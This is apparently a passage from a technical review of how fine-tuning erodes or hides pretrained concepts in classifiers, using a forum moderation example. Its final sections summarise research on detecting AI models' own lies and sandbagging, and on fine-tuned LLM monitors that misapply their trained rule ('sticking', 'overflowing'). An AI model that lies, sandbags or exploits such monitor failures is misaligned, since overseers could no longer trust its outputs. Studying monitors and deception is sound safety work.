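Linear probes did better on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets. The two exceptions were designed to closely replicate the training data, where fine-tuning should do better according to the theory. The results also supported the theory's condition that the pretrained features must be good for linear probes to win. When the team started from an older pretrained model with weaker features, fine-tuning beat the linear probe on unfamiliar animals by 71% to 66%.

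Overfitting in the usual sense doesn't explain the gap. The team also chose the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best results on the unfamiliar data itself, and linear probes still led by 67.1% to 61.3%.

Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but in the linear theory features in uncovered directions don't move at all, and the unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far as the familiar ones. Some movement was expected, since real images of unfamiliar animals share most of their directions with the training images. Still, a mismatch between moved and unmoved features may be only part of what went wrong.

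These training sets also had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so a shortage of data can't be the cause. The results don't show how the comparison would look with a few hundred images.

### Training the head first

The combined method in the table is called linear probing then fine-tuning, or LP-FT. In the original two-input example, the probe brings *v* to 1, which reduces the training error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. With real data some error remains, but fine-tuning changes the features much less when the head starts near its final position. On the animal dataset, LP-FT moved them about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

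The method can also preserve the probe's mistakes. In the version of the example with *b*₁ = 0.5, the probe fits the training messages perfectly with the wrong head, so the second stage does not correct the wrong score for veiled threats.

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) tested LP-FT on text using RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and 13 classification datasets, one with only 225 training examples. LP-FT changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It also did better on familiar data and, in sentiment classification, on reviews and posts from unfamiliar sources.

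Their analysis gives a second reason the two-stage method works. During the probing stage the head's weights grow, because larger weights make the predicted probabilities more extreme and so keep lowering the loss. On the dataset with 225 examples, the head's size (norm) rose from about 1 to 25, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at about 1. Because a larger head turns a small change in a feature into a large change in the score, the second stage can correct the remaining errors with small changes to the features.

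The large head also makes the model overconfident. On one dataset, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points after LP-FT, compared with 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant reduced the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for ordinary fine-tuning. A forum that sends only borderline cases to human moderators would need this correction because it relies on the probabilities as well as the labels.

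Tomihari and Sato also show that, in a linear approximation, LoRA affects the features much as full fine-tuning does, apart from a scale factor, so it can distort them too. On RTE, a sentence-pair dataset used in the OPT experiments, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 units when it started with a new head and by 4.6 when the head had been trained first.

Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) does not always preserve features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes simulations in which a small pretrained network was trained on a new task. LP-FT distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Linear probing alone was the only method that couldn't fit the training data, so the old features were evidently not enough for the new task. When features have to change to fit the data, starting from a good head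 can't prevent large changes to them.

### Models with broader pretraining can lose more

Kumar and colleagues expected the gap between fine-tuning and linear probing to widen as pretrained features improved. Results published two years later are more extreme than their theory can explain. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, took eight variants of the ImageNet photo collection, including sketches, cartoons and blurred images. They fine-tuned models on one variant, tested them on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. The table shows results for models with the same architecture, with changes in percentage points:

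| Pretraining data | Average accuracy before | Change after full fine-tuning | Change after LP-FT | Change after linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, over a million images | 42% | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 57% | −5.5 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| LAION-2B, two billion images | 60% | −38.1 | −37.1 | −2.0 |

The model with by far the most pretraining data went from the highest accuracy to the lowest. Its high starting accuracy can't fully explain the drop, because the ImageNet-21K model started almost as high and lost much less.

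An untrained head can't be the reason either. All of these models came with a head that already recognized the ImageNet categories, and training the head first barely reduced the loss. A good head protects the features in the two-input example, but it didn't in these models. Linear probing caused little damage, so the harm came from changes to the features, but apparently not through the mechanism that Kumar and colleagues describe.

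The researchers also ran a version that closely fits the definition of erosion. CLIP models can classify an image without labeled examples by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories, much like prompting. A CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B averaged 53.5% on the ImageNet variants this way and 16.1% after fine-tuning. Smaller CLIP models lost 7 points when pretrained on 100 million images, 24 on 400 million and 33 on two billion.

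Hwang and colleagues ruled out several explanations. CLIP's training method doesn't explain the losses, because CLIP models with less pretraining data lost far less accuracy. The models that lost the most learned the new data more slowly than the others, which is evidence against overfitting. The losses also persisted at a much lower learning rate. The size of the fine-tuning set did matter, and with only a few images per category, the LAION-2B model lost accuracy even on new images from the collection it was training on. The underlying cause remains unknown.

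Language models show a similar but much weaker effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion word fragments was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version was about 3% worse at following them and 2% worse on a set of science questions. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion fragments.

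In very small models that they trained themselves, Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning at the same learning rate did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted, and so did random noise of a fixed size. They explain this with a linear network that learns features one at a time. Fine-tuning changes the strength of feature *n* from *σ*ₙ to the *τ*ₙ that the new task requires, which adds roughly (*τ*ₙ − *σ*ₙ)² to the error on the original task. A feature that pretraining hasn't reached yet has a strength of zero and stays there during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't damage it. Longer pretraining teaches the network more features, so fine-tuning can damage more of them.

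That account fits the finding that models with little prompted ability had little to lose. But it doesn't settle whether stronger language models erode more. Springer and colleagues mostly measured general abilities rather than the concept the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and their effects of 2% to 3% are far smaller than the 38 points the image model lost.

### When a correction spreads to other inputs

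A prompted language model already has a working head. In the two-input example, this corresponds to starting at *v* = 1 with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, where every score is correct. If the labels agree with the model, training changes nothing. But suppose the moderators decide that open abuse should score only 0.5. Because *v*² − *b*₁² starts at zero and stays there, training ends with *v* and *b*₁ both at 0.707. The score for open abuse is then 0.5, as intended, but the score for veiled threats also falls, from 1 to 0.707. No one labeled a veiled threat or wanted that score to change, so in this case the fine-tuned model is worse than its starting point.

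In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study this kind of side effect in general. They define *spillover* as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other set of inputs. In the example, the output's responses to small changes in the weights (*v*, *b*₁, *b*₂) are (1, 1, 0) for open abuse and (1, 0, 1) for a veiled threat. The two inputs have nothing in common, but both outputs depend on *v*, so correcting one by changing *v* also changes the other.

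For small weight changes, their theorem gives a minimum:

spillover ≥ *c* × (*γr* / *s*)²,

where *c* is a constant, *r* is the total size of the correction the training labels demand, and *s* is the greatest sensitivity of the training outputs to the weights. The overlap *γ* is the smallest typical effect on the other inputs of a weight change of size 1, counting only changes in the directions that the training examples use. If *γ* is above zero, any real correction must spill over.

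Simulations with a linear model and a small attention network agreed with the theorem. Awasthi and colleagues pretrained each model on two groups of inputs, changed the labels of a few dozen examples from one group, and measured the effect on the other. This spillover increased with the overlap. Greater distance between the groups didn't reduce it, and in one series of tests spillover grew as the second group moved farther away. A penalty on weight changes kept the weights closer to their starting values but didn't eliminate the spillover, so methods that limit forgetting by keeping a model near its starting point may not eliminate it either.

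Spillover counts any change in output, including improvements, so it isn't necessarily harmful. A forum that trains its model to recognize one kind of insult, for example, wants it to recognize other kinds too. The theorem also assumes squared error rather than the loss that classifiers normally use, and its guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues offer the theorem as a possible explanation for the broad changes in behavior that narrow fine-tuning sometimes causes in language models, but they didn't test any large language models and say that such tests are still needed.

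### From image models to language models

The untrained head is the part of the theory that applies least well to language models, because researchers often fine-tune them to answer a prompt with a label such as "yes" or "no", which keeps the pretrained head. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that experiments of this kind aren't directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues. The stance models that Cruickshank and Ng fine-tuned, for instance, kept their pretrained heads, so a new head can't explain their losses. Spillover could explain them, since the conflicting definitions of stance meant that the models had to make real corrections to fit the training labels.

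A mismatch can also arise deeper inside a model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes "readout misalignment", in which training rotates or rescales a feature but the next layer still reads it the old way. A language model has dozens of layers that use the output of earlier ones, so this could happen even if the final head started out perfect.

The assumption about good features has some direct support in language models. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned 11 models on new relations created from ones they already knew. In all 11 models, the new relations generalized better when a linear probe could read the answers to the original relation before fine-tuning. This held even after allowing for how well the model could recall those answers.

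Protecting a model's existing features helps less when those features weren't very good to begin with. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), a small language model learned facts about invented people and then had to combine two of those facts to answer a question. Keeping its internal features close to their starting values raised accuracy from 22% to 24–29%. Training it to imitate the features of a better model, which differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, raised accuracy to 40%.

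The spillover theorem assumes that the weights move so little that a linear approximation describes the model well. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this isn't always true of fine-tuning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares real fine-tuning with its linear approximation in small models trained on artificial grammars. The approximation only partly reproduced how fine-tuning changed which strings the models generated, because it treats each output's sensitivity to the weights as fixed, while in the real models that sensitivity kept changing during training.

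For a forum with 200 labels, the image results are better evidence of how fine-tuning distorts features than of how large the loss would be. Tomihari and Sato tested conditions closest to the forum's, but they compared fine-tuning methods with each other, not with a prompted model.

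## Whether the concept is lost or only harder to reach

Distorted features are only one possible reason for a fine-tuned classifier's failures. Suppose the forum's starting model flagged posts that published someone's home address, but misses them after fine-tuning on 200 messages that included none. Its features may no longer separate an address posted to intimidate from one posted to advertise a yard sale. Or the features may still separate the two, but the output scores now favor the kinds of message in the labeled set. The model may also still flag the post as a problem but give it the wrong label, such as "spam".

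Accuracy on address posts falls in all three cases, but the repairs differ. If the features are gone, they have to be retrained or restored from the original weights. Changing one number might be enough to correct a bias in the scores.

### Measuring what the features still distinguish

To measure concept forgetting, Mukhoti and colleagues choose a dataset *D* that played no part in the fine-tuning. They train one linear probe on the starting model's features and another on the fine-tuned model's features, using labeled images from *D* both times, and calculate

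Δ(*D*) = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before.

A negative value means concept forgetting. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy could be used instead and needs no probe, but it depends on comparing the output of an image network with that of a text network, and most fine-tuning methods change only the image network. The two outputs can then become misaligned, so that CLIP fails to match images to written descriptions even though the image network still separates the categories. A new probe avoids this problem because it adapts to the changed features.

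The team fine-tuned a CLIP model on ten tasks with six methods. The table shows results for two of them. Each figure is the average change in probe accuracy, in percentage points, across seven or eight of the other datasets.

| Fine-tuning task | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photos | −11.1 | −8.7 |
| Handwritten digits | −8.8 | −6.0 |
| German traffic signs | −5.9 | −0.9 |
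| Satellite images | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| Aerial scenes | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| Textures | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Car models | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 100 kinds of animals, plants and objects | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning on the two digit tasks did the most damage, although each had at least 60,000 training images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain it. Perhaps reading digits requires few of the features that CLIP uses for textures or landscapes. Training the head first reduced the damage on every task, as the theory of feature distortion predicts. LDIFS, a penalty on changes to the features, nearly eliminated it.

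Larger models lost less performance on other datasets. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest CLIP model lost 2.3 points on five other datasets, while a much smaller CLIP model lost 4.0. Hwang and colleagues found that broader pretraining led to larger losses, but they varied the pretraining data and kept the architecture the same, so the two findings are compatible.

A probe can miss damage because it is trained on labeled data that the model's users don't have. Mukhoti and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of labeled images, which may be enough to reconstruct a distinction from weak traces. A probe can also overstate the damage, because it can find only straight boundaries and would miss a distinction that fine-tuning had merely rearranged in a more complicated way. These experiments tested concepts other than the one used in fine-tuning, such as traffic signs after training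 on digits, so they don't measure erosion.

### Scores that favor the trained categories

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned image classifiers on about half of the categories in a collection and tested them on all of the categories. For example, they took a model that had learned 1,000 categories from photos, fine-tuned it on sketches of 500 of them, and tested it on sketches of all 1,000. Across two such collections of drawings and sketches, accuracy on the categories left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

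The model's features, however, became better at distinguishing the absent categories. Mai and colleagues averaged the features of some labeled images in each category and assigned every new image to the category with the nearest average. By this test, accuracy on the absent categories rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. The full classifier also improved in an easier test where it could choose only among absent categories, with accuracy on the sketches rising from 30% to 55%.

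The probability that a classifier gives to an absent category *c* is a product of two factors:

*p*(*c*) = *p*(some absent category) × *p*(*c*, given that it is an absent one).

Fine-tuning made the model better at telling the absent categories apart, but ruined its ability to recognize that an image belonged to one of them. No training image came from an absent category, so lowering the logits of those categories always reduced the loss. Training changed their weights in the head in nearly the same direction, so their logits fell together and kept their order. Adding one constant to all of them can therefore undo much of the damage.

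A forum might sort messages into ordinary, insult and doxxing (publishing private details such as an address), with no doxxing in its labeled set. These logits are invented:

| Message | Ordinary | Insult | Doxxing | Doxxing plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address post, before fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Address post, after fine-tuning | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary training message, after | 6.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
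| Insulting training message, after | 0.5 | 7.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The model chooses the label with the highest logit. After fine-tuning, it labels the address post ordinary and gives doxxing a probability of 26%. Adding 2 to the doxxing logit raises that probability to 72% and corrects the label, without changing the labels of the two training messages. Adding more than 7 would make the model mislabel the ordinary training message as doxxing.

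The forum can estimate the constant without any examples of doxxing. Mai and colleagues reason that a well-calibrated model gives wrong categories similar logits whether or not they were in the fine-tuning data, so their simpler method compares only the wrong categories for each training message. For the ordinary message, the wrong trained category (insult) scores 1.5 and doxxing scores −1.0, a gap of 2.5. For the insulting message, the gap is 1.5. The constant is the average of the two gaps, 2.

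Their other method hides some of the trained categories, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the rest, and finds the constant that balances accuracy between the two groups. It repeats this three times with different splits. The forum couldn't use it because hiding one of its two trained categories would leave only one to train on.

The table gives accuracy in percent on absent categories, then on trained ones:

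| Model | Drawings and sketches | Eight varied datasets | Household and office objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.8 / 23.5 | 57.4 / 59.3 | 65.5 / 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.5 / 81.3 | 39.1 / 86.4 | 22.4 / 88.3 |
| Constant from logit gaps | 30.5 / 80.3 | 48.2 / 85.3 | 44.9 / 87.7 |
| Constant from hidden categories | 54.0 / 60.1 | 67.8 / 47.1 | 63.1 / 82.3 |
| Constant chosen on the test data | 47.6 / 73.6 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 66.9 / 79.1 |

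When the constant was chosen on the test data, the fine-tuned model beat the starting model on both trained and absent categories in every case, so on average the scores were the main problem. The constant is harder to find without the test data. Estimating it from logit gaps barely lowered accuracy on trained categories but left accuracy on absent ones well below the starting model's in two of the three columns. Estimating it by hiding categories gave a constant that was far too large on the eight varied datasets, where overall accuracy was slightly below the starting model's.

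On 5 of 16 dataset pairings, however, the features became worse at recognizing categories absent from the training data, though by less than four points. The benefits were smaller when the training data covered few categories, or only similar ones such as breeds of dog. They were also less reliable with Adam and similar optimizers, which did damage at badly chosen learning rates. This is a reason for caution with language models, which developers usually train with Adam or a similar optimizer.

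A constant also helps much less with a classifier that answers only "yes" or "no", because adding it to the "yes" logit only moves the threshold for flagging. If address posts no longer score higher than ordinary messages, their AUC has fallen, and changing the threshold can't raise it.

### Opposite results from the same starting model

The EuroSAT dataset, which contains satellite images in ten categories of land, shows how these two studies can both be right. Both teams fine-tuned the same size of CLIP model on it.

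Mai and colleagues trained on five of the ten categories. The classifier's accuracy on the other five fell from 20% to 1%, but accuracy rose from 78% to 88% when each example was assigned to the category whose average features were nearest. Mukhoti and colleagues trained on all ten categories and tested the features on eight other datasets, including traffic signs and digits, where probe accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average.

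The absent categories in the first experiment still consisted of satellite images. Using a simplified two-layer network, Mai and colleagues show that each training step shifts the features of an image from an absent category by the same corrections it makes for the training images, each weighted by how similar that training image is to the absent one. If the corrections adjust the network to images taken from above, they help with forests and rivers alike. They do not help with traffic signs, and may remove features needed to recognize them.

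By analogy, the features for address posts on the same forum might survive fine-tuning better than those for bullying in an office chat system, where people write differently. Nobody has tested this on harassment. Both tests also require labeled examples of the missing category, so moderators who have never collected an address post can't run either.

### Finding an object but losing its name

Object detectors draw a box around each object and then label it, so finding an object can be tested separately from naming it. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several detectors on sets of 247 images (185 for training), which is close to the size of the forum's labeled set. They then tested the detectors on 21,861 objects of types that pretraining had covered but the fine-tuning labels had not.

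Their main measure, coverage, is the share of those objects that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes overlaps closely enough, whatever label the box gets. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Average precision also requires the right name. The results for OWLv2, a detector that takes the names of objects as text, were:

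| Measure | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, trained types | 63.79 | 79.77 | none |
| Coverage of untrained types, overlap of at least 0.5 | 97.96 | 78.00 | 20% |
| Coverage of untrained types, overlap of at least 0.7 | 90.06 | 37.82 | 58% |
| Average precision, untrained types | 55.64 | 7.17 | 87% |

Bui and colleagues conclude that the detector loses the ability to name objects before it loses the ability to locate them. They found the same order when they trained only part of the network, at all six depths they tried. The gap is smaller than the first and last losses on untrained types suggest, because badly placed boxes also lower average precision, and the stricter coverage figure shows that many boxes were badly placed. The finding also comes from only one detector and one set of images. The other detectors get a new output layer for the fine-tuning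 categories, so they can no longer name anything else.

The fine-tuning task's own test set could not have revealed the loss, because it contains no untrained types. Two detectors could give identical output on every image in it and still behave quite differently elsewhere. Bui and colleagues found two versions of another detector, YOLOX, that come close to this. Both scored 18.16 on images of car parts and damage, but at the stricter threshold one covered 61% of the untrained objects and the other covered 73%. When they compared YOLOX versions with different parts of the network frozen, the version with the better in-domain score also had better coverage in only 12% to 21% of pairs.

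Calibration can't repair coverage either. If three boxes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the detector keeps the top two, it will keep the same two after every score is halved, or rescaled in any other way that preserves the order. Adding a constant to the scores of the absent categories doesn't help if the detector ranks boxes by a general score for whether an object is present, because that score isn't tied to any category.

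Ranking the boxes differently could help a good deal. When Bui and colleagues counted all 8,400 boxes that YOLOX proposes for an image, losses of 10.5 and 17.8 points at the looser threshold shrank to 0.8 and 2.4. The detector still proposed a box for most of the objects it seemed to have lost, but ranked it too low. At the stricter threshold, between a third and a half of the loss remained because the boxes had moved.

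The detectors got worse at what they had learned before. In a test of 752 object categories, three detectors lost 3 to 9 points of coverage on the 61 categories from their pretraining labels and gained 3 to 5 points on the rest. The language-model comparisons showed a similar pattern, with losses mostly where the starting model already had some ability.

Bui and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no further training. They replaced each weight in the fine-tuned model with a mixture of 75% of its fine-tuned value and 25% of its pretrained value, a form of weight averaging. Coverage improved for all three detectors on both sets of fine-tuning images. In-domain accuracy fell by at most 2.47 points, and by less than one point in four of the six cases. It fell much further when the pretrained values made up more of the mixture. On tabletop objects, YOLOX scored 80 with a quarter of the pretrained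 values, 67 with half and 24 with three quarters.

Mixing the weights alone recovered 6.3 points of YOLOX's coverage on one set of images and 2.7 on the other. Also mixing its normalization statistics, which are running averages that the network uses to rescale its features, provided about a third of the total gain on car images and more than half on tabletop objects. Language models generally don't store running averages of this kind, so the result may not fully carry over to them. The team didn't try the repair on OWLv2, so it is unknown whether it would bring back the names.

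### Fast suppression and slow loss in language models

Language models can also stop using what they have learned long before their features lose it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, researchers pretrained a small model on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The share of the other rules in the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero. But the model could still interpret those rules in its input, and it lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

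Lowering the learning rate *η*, which sets the size of each training step, slows the decay of features more than it slows suppression. Suppression comes from a consistent push, so after *t* steps the weights have moved a distance proportional to *ηt*. Features decay because of random differences between batches, which partly cancel out, so that movement grows only as *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for suppression and 1/*η*² for decay. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before the model stops using a rule and quadruples the number before its features for the rule are gone.

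A model pretrained on English and French behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its features for French began to degrade only later. Until they did, putting French back into the training data immediately restored the model's ability to write it. In two larger models for writing code, they saw this delay only in some cases.

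A forum that trains a model on 200 messages in batches of eight takes 75 steps to make three passes. A run that short may well suppress a category without erasing it, although the point at which suppression becomes erasure depends on the model and the learning rate. The forum's model would also see each message three times, whereas the grammar model got new text at every step. Suppression can still do harm when the features survive. In the grammar experiments, the longer the model had been fine-tuned, the longer it took to relearn the missing rules, even while probes still found the features intact.

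Training time probably doesn't explain why the two image studies disagree, because Mai and colleagues found better features for absent categories even after 50 passes through the data.

### Features that the answer doesn't use

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for where information gets lost between a language model's features and its answer. The study compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI.

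Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a typical AUC of about 0.83 on chat messages and 0.97 on newspaper articles. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Given the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. On textbook summaries, for example, the AUC of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from about 0.88 to 0.68 after post-training.

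Probes trained on the base models' features for the text worked almost as well on the post-trained versions. They transferred much less well at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. In four of the six model families, even new probes trained at that position did worse on at least one type of text after post-training. Some of the information was still present in the features of the text but no longer fully reached the answer.

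Laubrock tested whether the concept was lost or only harder to reach by swapping internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model called Apertus. On textbook summaries, the model's AUC was about 0.62 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.49 after. When Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned version's states for the text with the base version's, halfway through the network, the AUC stayed low, at 0.47. Replacing the states for the question that followed the text raised it to 0.61. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows which states changed the answer. In earlier layers, however, the states for the text also carried part of the change.

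In the study, simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better. A successful probe may therefore show only that the model retains clues from the wording, not that it ever had a concept of AI writing. Post-training sometimes improves answers. On negated statements, probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training fixed their answers.

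Laubrock's last experiment, the closest to the forum's situation, used LoRA and added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it began rating human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Probe results for the features of the text hardly changed. Some features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chats, and a probe trained only on news made the same mistake as the model. The features could still have supported correct answers, but the model had learned a rule that worked for news.

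## How a model learns the dataset's rule instead of the stated one

Fine-tuned models often learn a rule that works only for data like their training set, as Laubrock's model did with news. This happens because a labeled set usually fits several rules, and the loss doesn't favor the one the developers intended.

Suppose the forum wants to flag messages that threaten harm, and the rules "threatens harm" and "contains a violent word" agree on 98% of its messages. The other 2% include the message about the lock on the back door, which is a threat with no violent word, and "I could murder a curry", which contains "murder" but is harmless. Only messages like these show which rule is right. A random set of 100 messages contains two of them on average, but there is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that it contains none, in which case both rules fit every label.

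Two such messages may not be enough either, because the violent-word rule still gets 98 labels out of 100 right and the two exceptions look like labeling mistakes. A large model can also memorize the exceptions and apply the crude rule to everything else. If the forum tests the classifier on new random messages, the crude rule scores about 98% again, a score most moderators would be happy with.

A bigger random sample helps in this example. With 1,000 messages, the expected number of informative ones is 20, and the chance of having none is about two in a billion. But this works only because the two rules sometimes disagree on the forum's messages. If they agreed on every message the forum could collect, adding more labels would not help distinguish them.

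### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on new images made the same way. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners.

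The network could not have learned from those images that people cared about shape. When several rules fit the data, the outcome depends on which kind of rule the model learns most easily, and pretraining strongly influences this in a language model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) notes that language systems fine-tuned from pretrained models, sometimes on only a few hundred examples, still often rely on shortcuts.

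Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how pretraining affects which rule a model learns. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on about 10,000 sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. For example, every sentence labeled 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the". In the test sentences, the two rules gave different labels. A score of 1 meant the model always followed the grammatical rule, −1 meant it always followed the superficial one, and 0 meant it favored neither.

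Most of the models could learn either rule when only that rule fit the labels, so they had the features for both. When both rules fit, models pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly learned the superficial one. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, learned the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often learned the superficial one. A model can evidently have grammatical features without tending to use them, and that tendency took far more pretraining to develop.

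When 0.3% of the training sentences (about 30) contradicted the superficial rule, the model pretrained on a billion words mostly switched to the grammatical one. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed up to 1%. The forum's two messages are a larger share (2%) but a much smaller number, and the experiments didn't vary the size of the training set, so they don't show which matters. Today's models have had much more pretraining, which should help. But recognizing a veiled threat takes knowledge of people and situations, and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining to prefer such complex features than to prefer the grammatical ones they tested.

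The same ambiguity arises in prompting when the worked examples fit two rules, but a prompt can also state the intended one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that instructions can shift GPT-3 models toward the intended feature, although strong prior preferences are hard to overcome.

Fine-tuning can even replace a good rule that the model already follows. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, put a marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set and left the positive reviews unmarked. Fine-tuning on this set cut a 500-million-weight Qwen model's accuracy on test reviews from about 87% to about 51%, although few real datasets contain such a perfect clue. Following the marker alone would have classified roughly half of the test reviews correctly. The training reviews still expressed their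 sentiment in words, but the model's existing rule misclassified some of them and the marker classified them all correctly, which is probably why training favored the marker.

The misleading clues in real datasets are usually less obvious. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the way people collect a dataset can tie the task to an incidental property, and that fine-tuning then teaches the model both. For instance, if moderators took most of their examples of threats from one discussion about football, a classifier trained on them might learn to flag posts about football.

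Learning a shortcut doesn't always make a model worse. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Google's Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies, such as statements that contradicted the model's own answer to a neutral question. On the types of lie included in training, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting. The skill carried over between settings that looked alike, such as falsely denying an ability and playing chess badly on purpose, but not from factual lies to role-play.

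Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. That fits the pattern, but their labels were uncertain. A careful check changed about a quarter of them, and a model may have no access to the real cause of its own answer. Whatever the explanation, the detectors showed a large generalization gap and, on average, little sign of erosion.

### When the trained rule overrides the prompt

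A fine-tuned classifier often still receives a prompt that states the rule. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) examined how well such a classifier handles a new question. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion weights using LoRA. Each training example contained a question, a text and a single-token label, 1 for yes or 0 for no. Only the label counted toward the loss.

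Two datasets contained 50,000 synthetic conversations each, labeled by whether the user wanted help with cyber harm or with chemical harm. Another had 25,000 film reviews labeled by sentiment. A fourth had 4,000 transcripts of AI agents, labeled by whether the agent took a dangerous action that nobody requested.

Martin and Roger trained a model to classify harm, then gave it similar conversations with a new question, "Is the user French?" The model still answered yes to conversations containing the kinds of harm it had learned to flag, although it would have answered correctly before training. They call it *sticking* when a model applies the rule it was trained on even though the prompt states another.

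They also observed *overflowing*, where a model applies a broader rule than the one in the prompt. After training on cyber harm, a model also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though the prompt still covered only cyberattacks.

Both failures resemble the violent-word problem, except that the competing rules agree on 100% of the training examples instead of 98%. When every example asks about cyber harm, a model can fit the labels by following the prompt or by ignoring it and always looking for cyber harm. If the only harmful conversations are about cyberattacks, "is this cyber harm?" and "is this harmful?" always have the same answer. More conversations of the same kind can't separate these rules, so the failures can occur even with tens of thousands of examples.

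Sticking is an unusual failure because the texts are familiar and only the question is new. The forum would encounter this problem if it reused its harassment classifier to find spoilers in the same discussions. Overflowing would occur if the classifier started flagging spam as harassment, which would lower precision without causing it to miss any threats. Guard models trained on one safety policy could have both problems when a company changes the policy.

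Martin and Roger describe these failures as edge cases, and most of their results favor fine-tuning. Training only on cyber harm improved performance on agent transcripts 75% as much as training on such transcripts directly. When they had some agent transcripts to train on, adding cyber conversations helped further, even at 14 cyber examples per transcript. Performance did not change when they reworded the prompt or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0. The 8-billion-parameter model's AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.94 when it could reason before answering, although its training had included no reasoning.

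So the trained models hadn't stopped using prompts in general. Martin and Roger suggest that sticking didn't affect the agent transcripts because those transcripts differ enough from the cyber conversations. Scores on general benchmarks didn't fall either. After training on 42,000 cyber examples, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, was 0.856, compared with 0.854 before. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 0.596, compared with 0.595 before. A model can evidently keep its score on a general test of instruction following and still ignore a new instruction about the kind of text it was trained on.

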